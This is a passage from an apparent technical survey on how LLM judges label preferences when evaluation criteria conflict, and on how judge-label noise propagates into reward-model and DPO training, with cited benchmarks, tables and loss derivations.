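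Few labeling prompts tell the judge to abstain. When the same six models read the full answers and had to say which was better overall, with ties allowed, they named a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. All 849 would remain undecided even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as the other criteria.

Reasoning nearly eliminates the rule-breaking. In a further test, three models judged all 180 possible conflict patterns in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds. With reasoning on, they broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments, compared with 2,075 with it off. They also got every dominance and equality pair right, so they were not abstaining on everything.

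But a model cannot work out by reasoning how to weigh conflicting criteria if nobody has stated the trade-off. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, read the full text of 200 conflict pairs in both orders, giving 400 judgments. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 judgments, although it could have answered "undetermined". Few of these were due to misreading, since in 153 of the 176 its verdicts on all five criteria matched the program's. In 119 it gave no reason for putting one set of criteria above the other.

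How often it named a winner depended on how lopsided the count was:

| Criteria won by each response | Judgments | Share given a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

When one response won on more criteria, GPT-6.1-sol always chose that response if it named a winner. This time the judge could see what each criterion was, so hidden names do not explain why it followed the majority. However, the tasks are synthetic, and the two prompts differed in output format as well as in the rule. If a judge behaves this way on real data, a model trained on its labels will learn to satisfy as many criteria as possible, regardless of how much each one matters.

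### Disagreement about the criteria themselves

The sorting procedure is only as reliable as the criterion scores. A program supplies these scores on TradeoffBench, but for ordinary responses, people and judges often disagree about which response is more helpful or more truthful.

Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each comparison on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. No language model took part. The researchers applied the strict Pareto rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with the same rater's overall preference. The two disagreed in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When the researchers replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' and kept everything else the same, disagreement rose to 780 cases, or 28.8%.

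Averaging does not cause the increase. In a follow-up on 2,175 cases, scores from a single other rater produced 29.9% disagreement, compared with 0.6% for the rater's own scores. The 0.6% may be somewhat too low, since people who have already chosen a winner may adjust their criterion scores to fit. Even so, a judge that follows the rubric perfectly can still disagree with a particular rater more than a quarter of the time because it scores the criteria differently.

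The same problem appears when reasoning judges score the criteria. Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed on the direction of every criterion. Under the explicit rule they gave four reasoning judges, the correct answer was always "undetermined". GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. In every case, the winner followed correctly from the judge's own criterion scores, but those scores did not show the conflict found in the raters' scores.

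In seven of those 23 comparisons, some raters preferred A overall and others preferred B. In four of the seven, the opposing raters had given exactly the same criterion scores, including how strongly they preferred each response. A single reference label for such a comparison reflects one person's trade-off, so a judge that contradicts it is not necessarily wrong.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark of criterion scoring, for judges that handle images as well as text. It has 425 prompts, each with two responses, and 1,425 human verdicts on single criteria such as clarity or freedom from hallucination. People favoured different responses on different criteria for 315 of the prompts, which gives 782 pairs of conflicting criteria. Three annotators judged each item, and the researchers kept a verdict only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called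 a tie.

Each judge considers one criterion at a time. Three metrics then summarise its verdicts:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge matches people on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflict prompts on which the judge also favours different responses on at least one pair of criteria that divided people's verdicts.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting criterion pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right. Coin flips would score 25%.

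The table gives results for five of the 25 judges, with open-ended tasks before the slash and reasoning tasks after it.

| Judge | Pluralistic accuracy (%) | Trade-off sensitivity (%) | Conflict matching rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.8 / 53.2 | 64.6 / 83.5 | 43.1 / 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 29.8 / 45.2 | 62.6 / 78.9 | 38.5 / 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.4 / 37.3 | 64.1 / 75.2 | 33.7 / 47.7 |
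| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.4 / 16.7 | 36.1 / 66.1 | 17.3 / 25.6 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 18.1 / 11.9 | 16.5 / 22.0 | 8.4 / 13.2 |

In both kinds of task, o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy. These scores should be lower than on typical data, because Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair on which three strong judges agreed about the overall winner. The judges also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

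Measuring accuracy one criterion at a time would miss a failure in UnifiedReward-7B. On open-ended tasks, it is right about 55% of the time on a single criterion. If its errors on different criteria were unrelated, it would get both sides of a conflict right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 8% of the time. On most prompts it picks the same winner whatever the criterion, which hides the conflict. UnifiedReward-7B was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to act as a judge, and it detects far fewer trade-offs than the original model. Training on overall verdicts may encourage this pattern, but R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, detected more trade-offs than the original on open-ended tasks and slightly fewer on reasoning tasks.

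### Error rates when the winner is fixed

To find out whether conflict raises a judge's error rate, researchers would need to state a trade-off rule, use it to determine the correct winners, and compare the judge's error rates with and without conflict on similar prompts. Few such measurements exist. TradeoffBench has the right controls, but the correct answer to its conflicts is always to abstain.

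*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating wrong verdicts from undecided ones, using 500 prompts from RM-Bench, where correctness always decides the winner. Both answers have the same style in the non-conflict condition, while the wrong answer is more elaborate in the conflict condition. The paper compares GPT-6 with JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns only probabilities for the possible verdicts.

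| Judge | Error rate, same style | Error rate, wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| JEV | 14.6% | 23.4% |

GPT-6's error rate barely changes, while JEV's rises by more than half. JEV seems to give answers some credit for elaborate writing, whether or not they are right. On chat prompts, it was 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 when the right answer was more elaborate and 9.1 points less accurate when the wrong answer was. Among JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when style favoured the wrong answer, compared with 1.5% when it favoured the right one.

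Elaborate style is a distraction here rather than a criterion the judge was asked to weigh, so the results may not carry over to conflicts between criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Still, both judges have flip rates well below the 60% in the invented conflict group. A weaker judge can exceed that rate, as Mistral-Small-24B did with the 70% reported earlier, also on RM-Bench. An auditor should therefore measure the rate for the judge in use instead of assuming that most conflict labels are wrong.

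### Dividing up the apparent error

When criteria conflict, a judge's apparent error can come from a consistent rule of its own, the lack of a specified way to weigh the criteria, or an ordinary mistake. The first two often occur together, since a judge without a trade-off rule has to decide on some other basis.

The best evidence for consistent rules comes from Cao and colleagues, who had 21 judges compare responses overall and on 87 attributes. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout answers, these judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, yet all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the other more insightful.

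Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts. Each judge's weights were stable across two halves of its data (reliability of 0.91 or higher), but different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The weights describe a judge's behaviour and may not match how it reaches a verdict internally.

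These weights appear to account for roughly a sixth of the disagreement with reference labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts but learned new weights from reference labels. Average agreement on unseen comparisons rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, which removed 5.5 of the 33.5 points of disagreement. This estimate is rough because a single set of linear weights per dataset misses priorities that change with the prompt. The remaining disagreement also includes misjudged attributes and disagreement among the people who supplied the labels.

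How much each of the three causes contributes depends on how easily the criteria can be checked. On TradeoffBench, all 176 of GPT-6.1-sol's unsupported winners disappeared when the prompt included the rule, so the missing rule caused them, and the model had used a majority count instead. On the 23 MultiPref conflicts, the prompt already included the rule, and every remaining winner came from criterion scores that differed from those of all four raters. If the raters are right, those are ordinary mistakes. Picks that change with the order of the responses, like most picks by the six small judges, are also ordinary mistakes, and better prompting or shuffling can deal with many of them.

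The stratified audit described earlier would find about 120 wrong labels among its 200 conflict comparisons. To separate the causes, the auditor can rerun the judge on all 200, with the responses in both orders, adding the trade-off rule to the prompt and requesting a score on each criterion. If a wrong label becomes right, the original prompt probably lacked necessary information. If it stays wrong and the judge's criterion scores differ from the reference scores, the judge assessed the responses incorrectly. If the scores match but the verdict is still wrong in both orders, the judge is probably applying a different trade-off rule from the one in the prompt. Including the 80 correctly labeled comparisons shows whether the new prompt makes any of those labels wrong.

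### Stating the trade-off

Putting the trade-off rule in the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it worked completely for GPT-6.1-sol on TradeoffBench. Smaller reasoning models did less well with the same rule and texts. Qwen3.8-27B still named a winner in 31 of 400 conflict judgments, and Qwen3-8B did so in 84. The rule in all these tests was to abstain, so developers would need to test separately how reliably a judge applies a rule that picks winners, such as "truthfulness outweighs brevity".

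Merely naming the criteria helps less. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, then compared the rubric with learned weights on the same attributes. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Original | Rubric naming six attributes | Learned weights on the same six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
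| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

With 256 reference labels per dataset, learning weights for all 87 attributes worked better than fine-tuning the judge on the same labels for all four models. With all the training labels, fine-tuning worked better for three of the four.

A partial rule settles some conflicts and leaves the rest open. Pan and colleagues tested this approach on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people score four criteria, one of them covering trust and safety, and also pick an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0% of the comparisons and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the cases where they made one. The researchers then allowed each criterion between 20% and 40% of the weight. This settles any conflict in which three criteria favour one response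 and one favours the other, because the majority's lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The weighted rule decided another 756 comparisons, but the disagreement rate on those was 3.9%.

They also tested a version that lets safety carry up to 55% of the weight. When safety is the only criterion against the majority, as in 238 of the 756, the majority's lowest lead becomes 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the comparison is undetermined again. A developer who worries about unsafe responses can use this rule to hold back exactly those labels.

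Inferring the weights from examples is riskier. On MultiPref, Pan and colleagues used up to four of each rater's past choices on conflict comparisons to narrow the acceptable weights. This decided 110 more comparisons, but of the 106 with a clear human preference, 16 (15%) were wrong. Allowing eight past choices per rater did not help.

### Judging each criterion separately

Another approach is to have the judge score only the criteria and let ordinary code apply the trade-off rule. The code always follows the rule and records why each response won. If the developers change the rule, they can recompute the labels without running the judge again.

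Separate scoring does not make the criterion scores more accurate. Pan and colleagues compared it with asking for criterion scores and a verdict together. They measured agreement with human criterion scores, averaged so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. With GPT-6.1-sol, agreement was 52.2% for separate scoring and 51.7% for joint scoring. With Qwen3.8-27B, it was 50.5% and 50.7%. The gains that Cao and colleagues found came from learning better weights, not from splitting up the judgment. Developers also can't count on other judges to correct the scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges repeated 73 of another model's 84 confident errors.

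Scoring criteria separately is still worthwhile when a program can check some of them, such as length or format, because the judge then has fewer chances to be wrong. Developers should also check whether one response wins on nearly every criterion, as happened with UnifiedReward-7B, because such scores will make comparisons with conflicting criteria look settled.

### Allowing "undecided"

Adding an "undecided" option achieves little without a rule for when to use it. The six small judges could answer "tie" under the ordinary prompt but almost never did when criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol had an "undetermined" option but still named a winner in 44% of conflict judgments. Reasoning judges use the option far more reliably when they have a clear rule about when to abstain.

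Reference labels need to allow for undecided cases too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. Its final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller answers. Forcing a choice can therefore lead a developer to pick the wrong judge as well as miscount its errors.

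Abstaining leaves no preference to train on. Recording an undetermined comparison as a soft label of 0.5 would make the Bradley–Terry loss pull the margin towards zero, teaching the model that the responses are equally good. It is safer to leave the comparison out until someone settles the trade-off.

Undetermined comparisons are also a good place to focus limited review time. On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues gave all four criteria equal weight, which produced 26,710 verdicts, 487 of which contradicted the person's overall choice. The partial rule left 2,222 of those verdicts undetermined, and this 8% contained 54% of the contradictory verdicts. Reviewers may not need to label each of these comparisons separately, because one decision about how to weigh two criteria against each other can settle every comparison with the same pattern of scores.

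## Working out which errors training can average away

A model can learn the right verdicts even when some labels are wrong and nothing marks which ones. When the model treats many comparisons as similar, it fits the label that most of them carry. Training therefore averages away errors that are in the minority among similar comparisons, but the model learns the errors where they are in the majority.

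The table shows how quickly this happens. It gives the chance that a learner adopts the wrong label if it pools some look-alike comparisons from the invented dataset and takes the majority label.

| Flip rate | 1 label | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (easy) | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 18% (uniform noise) | 18% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 30% (close) | 30% | 7.8% | under 0.1% |
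| 60% (conflict) | 60% | 75% | 98% |

Real training minimises a loss instead of counting votes, but with plenty of data and a flexible model the outcome is the same.

### The one-half test

Among comparisons that look like x to the learner, let η be the probability that response A is truly better, and let f be the flip rate. If the judge errs equally often whichever response is better, the share of labels favouring A is

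q = (1 − f)η + f(1 − η)

This is the two-step labeling model from earlier, except that the flip rate can now differ from one kind of comparison to another. Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

When f is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f is positive, so most labels favour the response that is more likely to be better. When f is exactly one half, the labels split evenly whichever response is better. When f is above one half, the factor is negative and most labels favour the wrong response, which makes these comparisons a majority-wrong region. The formula does not include the dataset's average flip rate.

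In the invented dataset, every comparison has a fixed correct winner. The better response gets 95% of the labels in the easy group, 70% in the close group and 40% in the conflict group. Suppose the learner can recognise the three groups and tell which response is better by the reference standard. With ample data, plain training (minimising the usual loss with no correction for noise) then produces the following results.

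| Group | Wrong labels | Wrong verdicts after training | Wrong labels, uniform noise | Wrong verdicts after training, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 0 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Close | 900 | 0 | 540 | 0 |
| Conflict | 600 | 1,000 | 180 | 0 |
| All | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0 |

The trained model is wrong on 10% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the labels it was trained on. It corrects the 1,200 labeling errors on easy and close comparisons, but it also gets wrong the 400 conflict comparisons that were labeled correctly, so the error rate on conflict comparisons rises from 60% to 100%. If the 18% error rate were the same across all comparisons, the trained model would make almost no errors.

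A less discriminating model could do better here. If the model can't tell conflict comparisons from close ones, there is no longer a region where most labels are wrong. Extra capacity helps a model learn finer distinctions, including the one between comparisons the judge usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning when an imperfect verifier, such as a set of software tests, determines which answers earn a reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified case with one good and one bad type of answer. It defines J as the rate at which the verifier accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When the verifier errs at the same rate f on both types, J equals 1 − 2f, which is positive only if f is below one half.

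*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with weak but useful test suites, for which J was positive on average. As predicted, wrong programs did not become more common in any of three model families. In one run, however, nearly half of the reward that leaked to wrong programs went to real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks. An average J can hide such concentration, as an average flip rate can.

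### What the consistency theorems guarantee

A learning method is consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible as the amount of data grows. Menon and colleagues prove that a method that is consistent on the noisy labels is also consistent on the true ones, provided that f(x), the probability that the label for x is wrong, is below one half everywhere and does not depend on which label is correct. The result covers the logistic loss used with Bradley–Terry, as long as the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule.

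They also bound the cost of the noise. The regret of a rule is its error rate minus that of the best possible rule, and

regret on true labels ≤ regret on noisy labels / (1 − 2 × highest flip rate)

Without its conflict group, the invented dataset would have a maximum flip rate of 30%, and the true regret would be at most 2.5 times the noisy regret. Adding a small group with a flip rate of 49% would raise that multiplier to 50. Menon and colleagues give a second bound that is less sensitive to such a group when it is rare. Neither bound applies to the full invented dataset, because its conflict group has a flip rate of 60%.

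The theorem covers only which response is more likely to be better. Suppose a developer wants to keep only comparisons in which more than 80% of people would prefer the same response. For a cutoff t, Menon and colleagues show that η is above t exactly when q is above t + f(1 − 2t). The developer would therefore need more than 77% of the observed labels to agree where the flip rate is 5%, but only more than 62% where it is 30%. Only a cutoff of ½ is the same at every flip rate, because f(1 − 2t) is then zero.

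Noise can also change which preferences look strongest. In an example from the same paper, the flip rate is half of η, the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A in one comparison and 90% do in another, the flip rates are 35% and 45%, so 56% and 54% of the noisy labels favor A. Both majorities are still correct, but the stronger preference looks weaker than the other.

Menon and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen when the flip rate is highest near η = ½ and falls steadily as the true preference becomes more lopsided. Errors on close comparisons fit that pattern, but errors on hidden flaws don't, because they occur where the quality gap is large. Even if the judge catches most hidden flaws, a model trained on its labels may learn to give those flaws less weight than small differences that are easy to see.

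### When errors favour one kind of response

The one-half test assumes that the judge errs equally often whichever response is better. A judge that favours long responses breaks this assumption, and shuffling the order of the responses doesn't help, because the judge favours the longer response in either position.

Suppose a model can't tell a group of comparisons apart, and the shorter response is better in 60% of them. The judge is always right when the longer response is better, but wrong 30% of the time when the shorter one is. Only 18% of its labels are wrong (0.6 × 0.3), but it picks the shorter response in 42% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7). The model therefore learns to prefer the longer response and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas the best available rule, always preferring the shorter response, would be wrong 40% of the time.

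The general formula needs two flip rates, f_A for comparisons in which A is better and f_B for those in which B is better:

q = (1 − f_A)η + f_B(1 − η)

This problem arises only when the learner can't reliably distinguish the better response. If it can, η is 0 or 1, only one of the two flip rates matters, and the one-half test works again. An auditor should therefore count errors separately by difficulty and by whether the shorter or longer response is better.

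### The limits of noisy labels

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much of the true preference survives in the labels. With two possible labels, their "relative signal strength" is

signal = (q − ½) / (η − ½), or 0 if this is negative

When the judge errs equally often in both directions, the signal equals 1 − 2f, or zero if that is negative. The signal is 0.9 for the easy group and 0.4 for the close group, the same as their Cohen's κ values in the audit. The conflict group's κ is −0.2, so its signal is 0.

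Zhu and colleagues use the signal to bound the error that remains after training on n noisy labels. Let ε be the share of comparisons with a signal of s or less, and let V measure the flexibility of the model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the last term of each bound:

- Plain training has an excess error of at most ε + √(V/n)/s, if the model can represent the rule that best fits the noisy labels.
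- No method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 + √(1/n)/s on every problem of this kind.

The last terms shrink as the data grows, so more comparisons can offset a weak signal. The number needed grows with 1/s². By this measure, close comparisons require about five times as much data as easy ones. The ε terms don't shrink with more data. If s is just below 0.4, ε is 10% in the invented dataset, so plain training's excess error settles at no more than 10%, which agrees with the count above. The best possible guarantee is 5%.

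The difference comes from knowing where the labels are useless. A learner with that knowledge could guess at random on the conflict comparisons and get 500 of them wrong instead of 1,000. With reference labels, it could do better still. If an audit against them shows that 60% of the conflict labels are wrong, reversing every conflict label leaves 40% wrong, and training can average those errors away. The lower bound rules this out only for methods limited to the noisy labels.

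Zhu and colleagues also estimated the size of the no-signal region in CIFAR-10N, a set of images that human labelers sorted into ten classes. In its worst set of labels, 40% were wrong, but they estimate that the most common label was wrong for at most 4% of images. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the true class can remain the most common label until 90% of labels are wrong. Preference data can tolerate fewer errors because it has only two possible verdicts, which lowers the limit to 50%.

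Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that noisy labels can be insufficient even without a flip rate above one half. They construct two possible truths that produce identical labels. Applied to comparisons, one version works like this:

- In one world, A is better in two-thirds of some look-alike comparisons. The judge mislabels a quarter of those and never errs when B is better. A wins ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the labels.
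- In the other world, A and B swap roles, and A again wins half of the labels.

More labels can't show which world is real, so any method must choose the wrong response in at least one world. Im and Grigas prove that when the sum of the two flip rates is capped at ρ, no method can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16, however large the dataset. This doesn't contradict the consistency theorem of Menon and colleagues, because the flip rate here depends on which response is better.

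Plain training has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. Since both bounds are proportional to ρ, Im and Grigas conclude that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary unless they make extra assumptions. That conclusion is about how the error scales with the noise. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 48, so one method could still perform much better than another in practice.

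### Why labels can't reveal their own flip rate

Suppose 60% of the labels on some look-alike comparisons favour response A. Each row of the table explains this equally well.

| How often A is truly better | Flip rate | Labels favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 60% |

The formula for q is one equation with two unknowns, η and f, so collecting more labels measures the 60% more precisely but can't separate η from f. The invented conflict group matches the last row, but its labels alone don't distinguish it from the first. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) makes the same point for any number of classes, and concludes that flip rates that vary by item can't be recovered from noisy labels without further assumptions.

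We could assume that every flip rate is below one half. This rules out the last row and identifies A as the better response, but it doesn't determine the flip rate. The assumption fails in a majority-wrong region.

Another assumption is that the flip rate is the same everywhere. If so, we can measure the rate for the whole dataset using anchor points, items whose true label is certain, such as maths problems with known answers. But if the rate varies, we can't infer anything about the conflict group from a 5% error rate on such problems. Anchor points don't help in the construction by Im and Grigas, even though it includes them.

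Researchers have also proposed assumptions about how flip rates vary. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several and adds one about the causes of the data. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) explains, for example, that under "part-dependent" noise each item's flip rates are a weighted mix of a few fixed patterns. Xu and colleagues assume that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and train a network to estimate f(x) (covered in a later section). These methods can return a flip rate for every comparison even when their assumptions are wrong.

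Several independent labels per item provide more information than one. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's flip rates, but only up to swapping the names of the classes. For preference labels, this means someone still has to establish whether the judge is usually right. For example, two independent labels that each have a flip rate of f disagree 2f(1 − f) of the time, which is 48% for both f = 0.4 and f = 0.6. Repeated calls to the same judge also aren't independent, since they tend to repeat the same mistake.

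Reference labels answer that question directly, and the stratified audit needed only 200 of them to settle it for the conflict group.

### Correct verdicts with smaller margins

A model can choose the right response in every comparison and still learn the wrong size of reward difference. Take comparisons in which the learner can see which response is better, and let m be the margin in favour of that response. With a flip rate of f, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

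−(1 − f) log σ(m) − f log σ(−m)

Its slope is σ(m) − (1 − f), which is zero when m = log((1 − f)/f). With perfect labels, the margin would keep growing without limit, but with noisy labels it settles at 2.94 for easy comparisons, 0.85 for close ones and −0.41 for conflict ones. Uniform noise of 18% would give a margin of 1.52 for all three.

The size of the margin matters when training weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to the result behind DPO, the optimal model multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(m/β), where m is the margin and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the new model would choose the better response if the starting model were equally likely to choose either.

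| Group | Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Close | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Conflict | −0.41 | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the judge's error rate exactly. A weaker penalty makes it follow the majority more consistently, which improves accuracy on close comparisons but reduces it on conflict comparisons. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model is ten times as likely to give the worse response, then at β = 1 the trained model chooses the better one 66% of the time in the easy group but only 19% of the time in the close group.

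Uneven shrinkage can also reverse comparisons that the judge never labeled. Suppose correctness should always outweigh tone, and consider three answers: one correct and curt, one wrong and curt, and one wrong and polite. The judge often misses the mistake, so the correct answer beats the wrong curt one in only 70% of labels. It easily detects tone, so the polite answer beats the wrong curt one in 95% of labels. Both majorities are right, but the reward model scores the correct answer only 0.85 above the wrong curt one and the polite answer 2.94 above it, so it ranks the polite wrong answer above the correct one. The consistency theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a model that can learn each comparison separately, while a reward model gives each response a single score.

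### Noise that only rescales rewards

Some noise shrinks every margin by the same factor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers an annotator who picks the better response with probability σ(aΔ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and a is the annotator's ability. An annotator with a = 0 guesses, and one with a very high a labels almost perfectly.

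The log-odds of these labels are aΔ, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the true rewards multiplied by a. The order of the responses doesn't change, which is enough, according to the paper, when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. When there is a penalty, multiplying its weight β by a restores the intended trade-off.

Enough labels can make up for a high error rate. In one example from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the responses' true rewards follow a normal distribution and the annotator labels only 67.5% of pairs correctly, but enough labels would recover the full order. The paper also tested similar noise on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had flipped labels. Results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though less tightly. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before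 the trend appears.

Experiments like this can't show that training tolerates regions where most labels are wrong, because σ(aΔ) is never below one half. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) has the same limitation. It uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and finds its method robust when noise flips those labels more often for similar preferences. It describes this noise as more realistic than uniform noise. That is true for close comparisons, but the noise leaves out judges that usually prefer a polished wrong answer.

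### Limited data and shared features

The theorems describe the result of training with ample data and a flexible model. With limited data, errors can do harm well before the flip rate reaches one half. Menon and colleagues trained a simple linear model to distinguish handwritten 6s from 7s, flipping labels more often for images near the boundary between the digits, but never more than half the time. Accuracy fell from 94.5% with 30% of the labels flipped to 68.7% with 45% flipped.

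Preference models also tolerate moderate random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B performed nearly as well with 25% of its training labels corrupted at random as it did with clean labels. Although the noise was spread evenly, performance fell more on harder chat and reasoning comparisons than on safety.

Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image network on noisy labels, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. Accuracy barely changed when they instead froze a network trained without those labels and fitted only a linear classifier to its features. The equivalent for preferences would be to train only the output layer of a reward model, although a model that simple may be unable to represent the right rule.

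A simple model has to use the same features for many kinds of comparison, so errors in one kind can affect what it learns about the others. Menon and colleagues show that, for a linear model with a particularly simple loss, each comparison's influence on the learned weights is multiplied by 1 − 2f. An easy comparison in the invented dataset therefore has more than twice the influence of a close one, and a conflict comparison pulls the weights in the wrong direction.

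A judge's bias towards length can spread this way. Suppose the longer response should win half of the 10,000 comparisons, but all 900 errors in the close group favour it and the other errors cancel out. The longer response then wins 59% of the labels. A reward model whose only input was length would give the longer response a bonus of log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 in every comparison, including the easy ones. A model with better features would learn a different bonus, which might not be zero.

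In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped labels in a human preference dataset. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 50%, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Randomly flipping half of the labels removes all information about quality, but the model's scores still followed length.

Wu also measured how much flipped labels shrink margins. For small margins, the formula above predicts that a flip rate of f multiplies them by about 1 − 2f, so a rate of 25% should halve them. The average margin halved at 16% for an 86-million-parameter model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped.

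Wu also flipped every label in a chosen 30% of the training pairs. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model's preferences flipped on 40% of pairs in the small-margin case and 23% in the large-margin case. If the model had learned the wrong preference on exactly the mislabeled pairs, both figures would have been 30%.

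The reason for the difference is unclear, and the difference conflicts with Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs do little harm to rankings. Real judges don't get every close pair wrong, so the test is an extreme case. But its result suggests that the one-half test can underestimate the damage from a majority-wrong region, because a model may also learn wrong verdicts on comparisons outside that region.

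## Correcting the loss with one overall error rate

The audit of the invented dataset measured an overall error rate of 18%. The simplest way to use this rate is to put it into the training loss as an assumed rate ε, without changing the labels. Conservative DPO uses ε to make the model less confident in every label, while robust DPO uses it to make the model more confident.

The ordinary loss on a comparison is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the recorded winner leads. If the label is wrong, the loss should be ℓ(−m).

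### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing, an older technique from classification, and treats the recorded winner as right with probability 1 − ε:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, this equals the ordinary loss plus εm. The added term penalises larger margins, so training on a single label stops at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.52 when ε is 0.18, whereas the ordinary loss would keep raising the margin. This cap limits the damage when a large network memorises a wrong label.

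Smoothing, though, is only an approximate model of noisy labels. If labels flip at rate ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is minus the log of that. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact one. Under uniform noise, minimising the exact loss recovers the clean preference probabilities, but smoothing applies the noise a second time. With 18% uniform noise, 82% of labels favour the better response and plain training settles at a margin of 1.52. Smoothing lowers the target to 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.705, and the margin to 0.87.

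### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the flipped loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the ordinary loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε). It is unbiased under uniform noise, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the clean label's loss. To prove this, let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response.

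- With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).
- With probability ε the label is wrong, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)] / (1 − 2ε).

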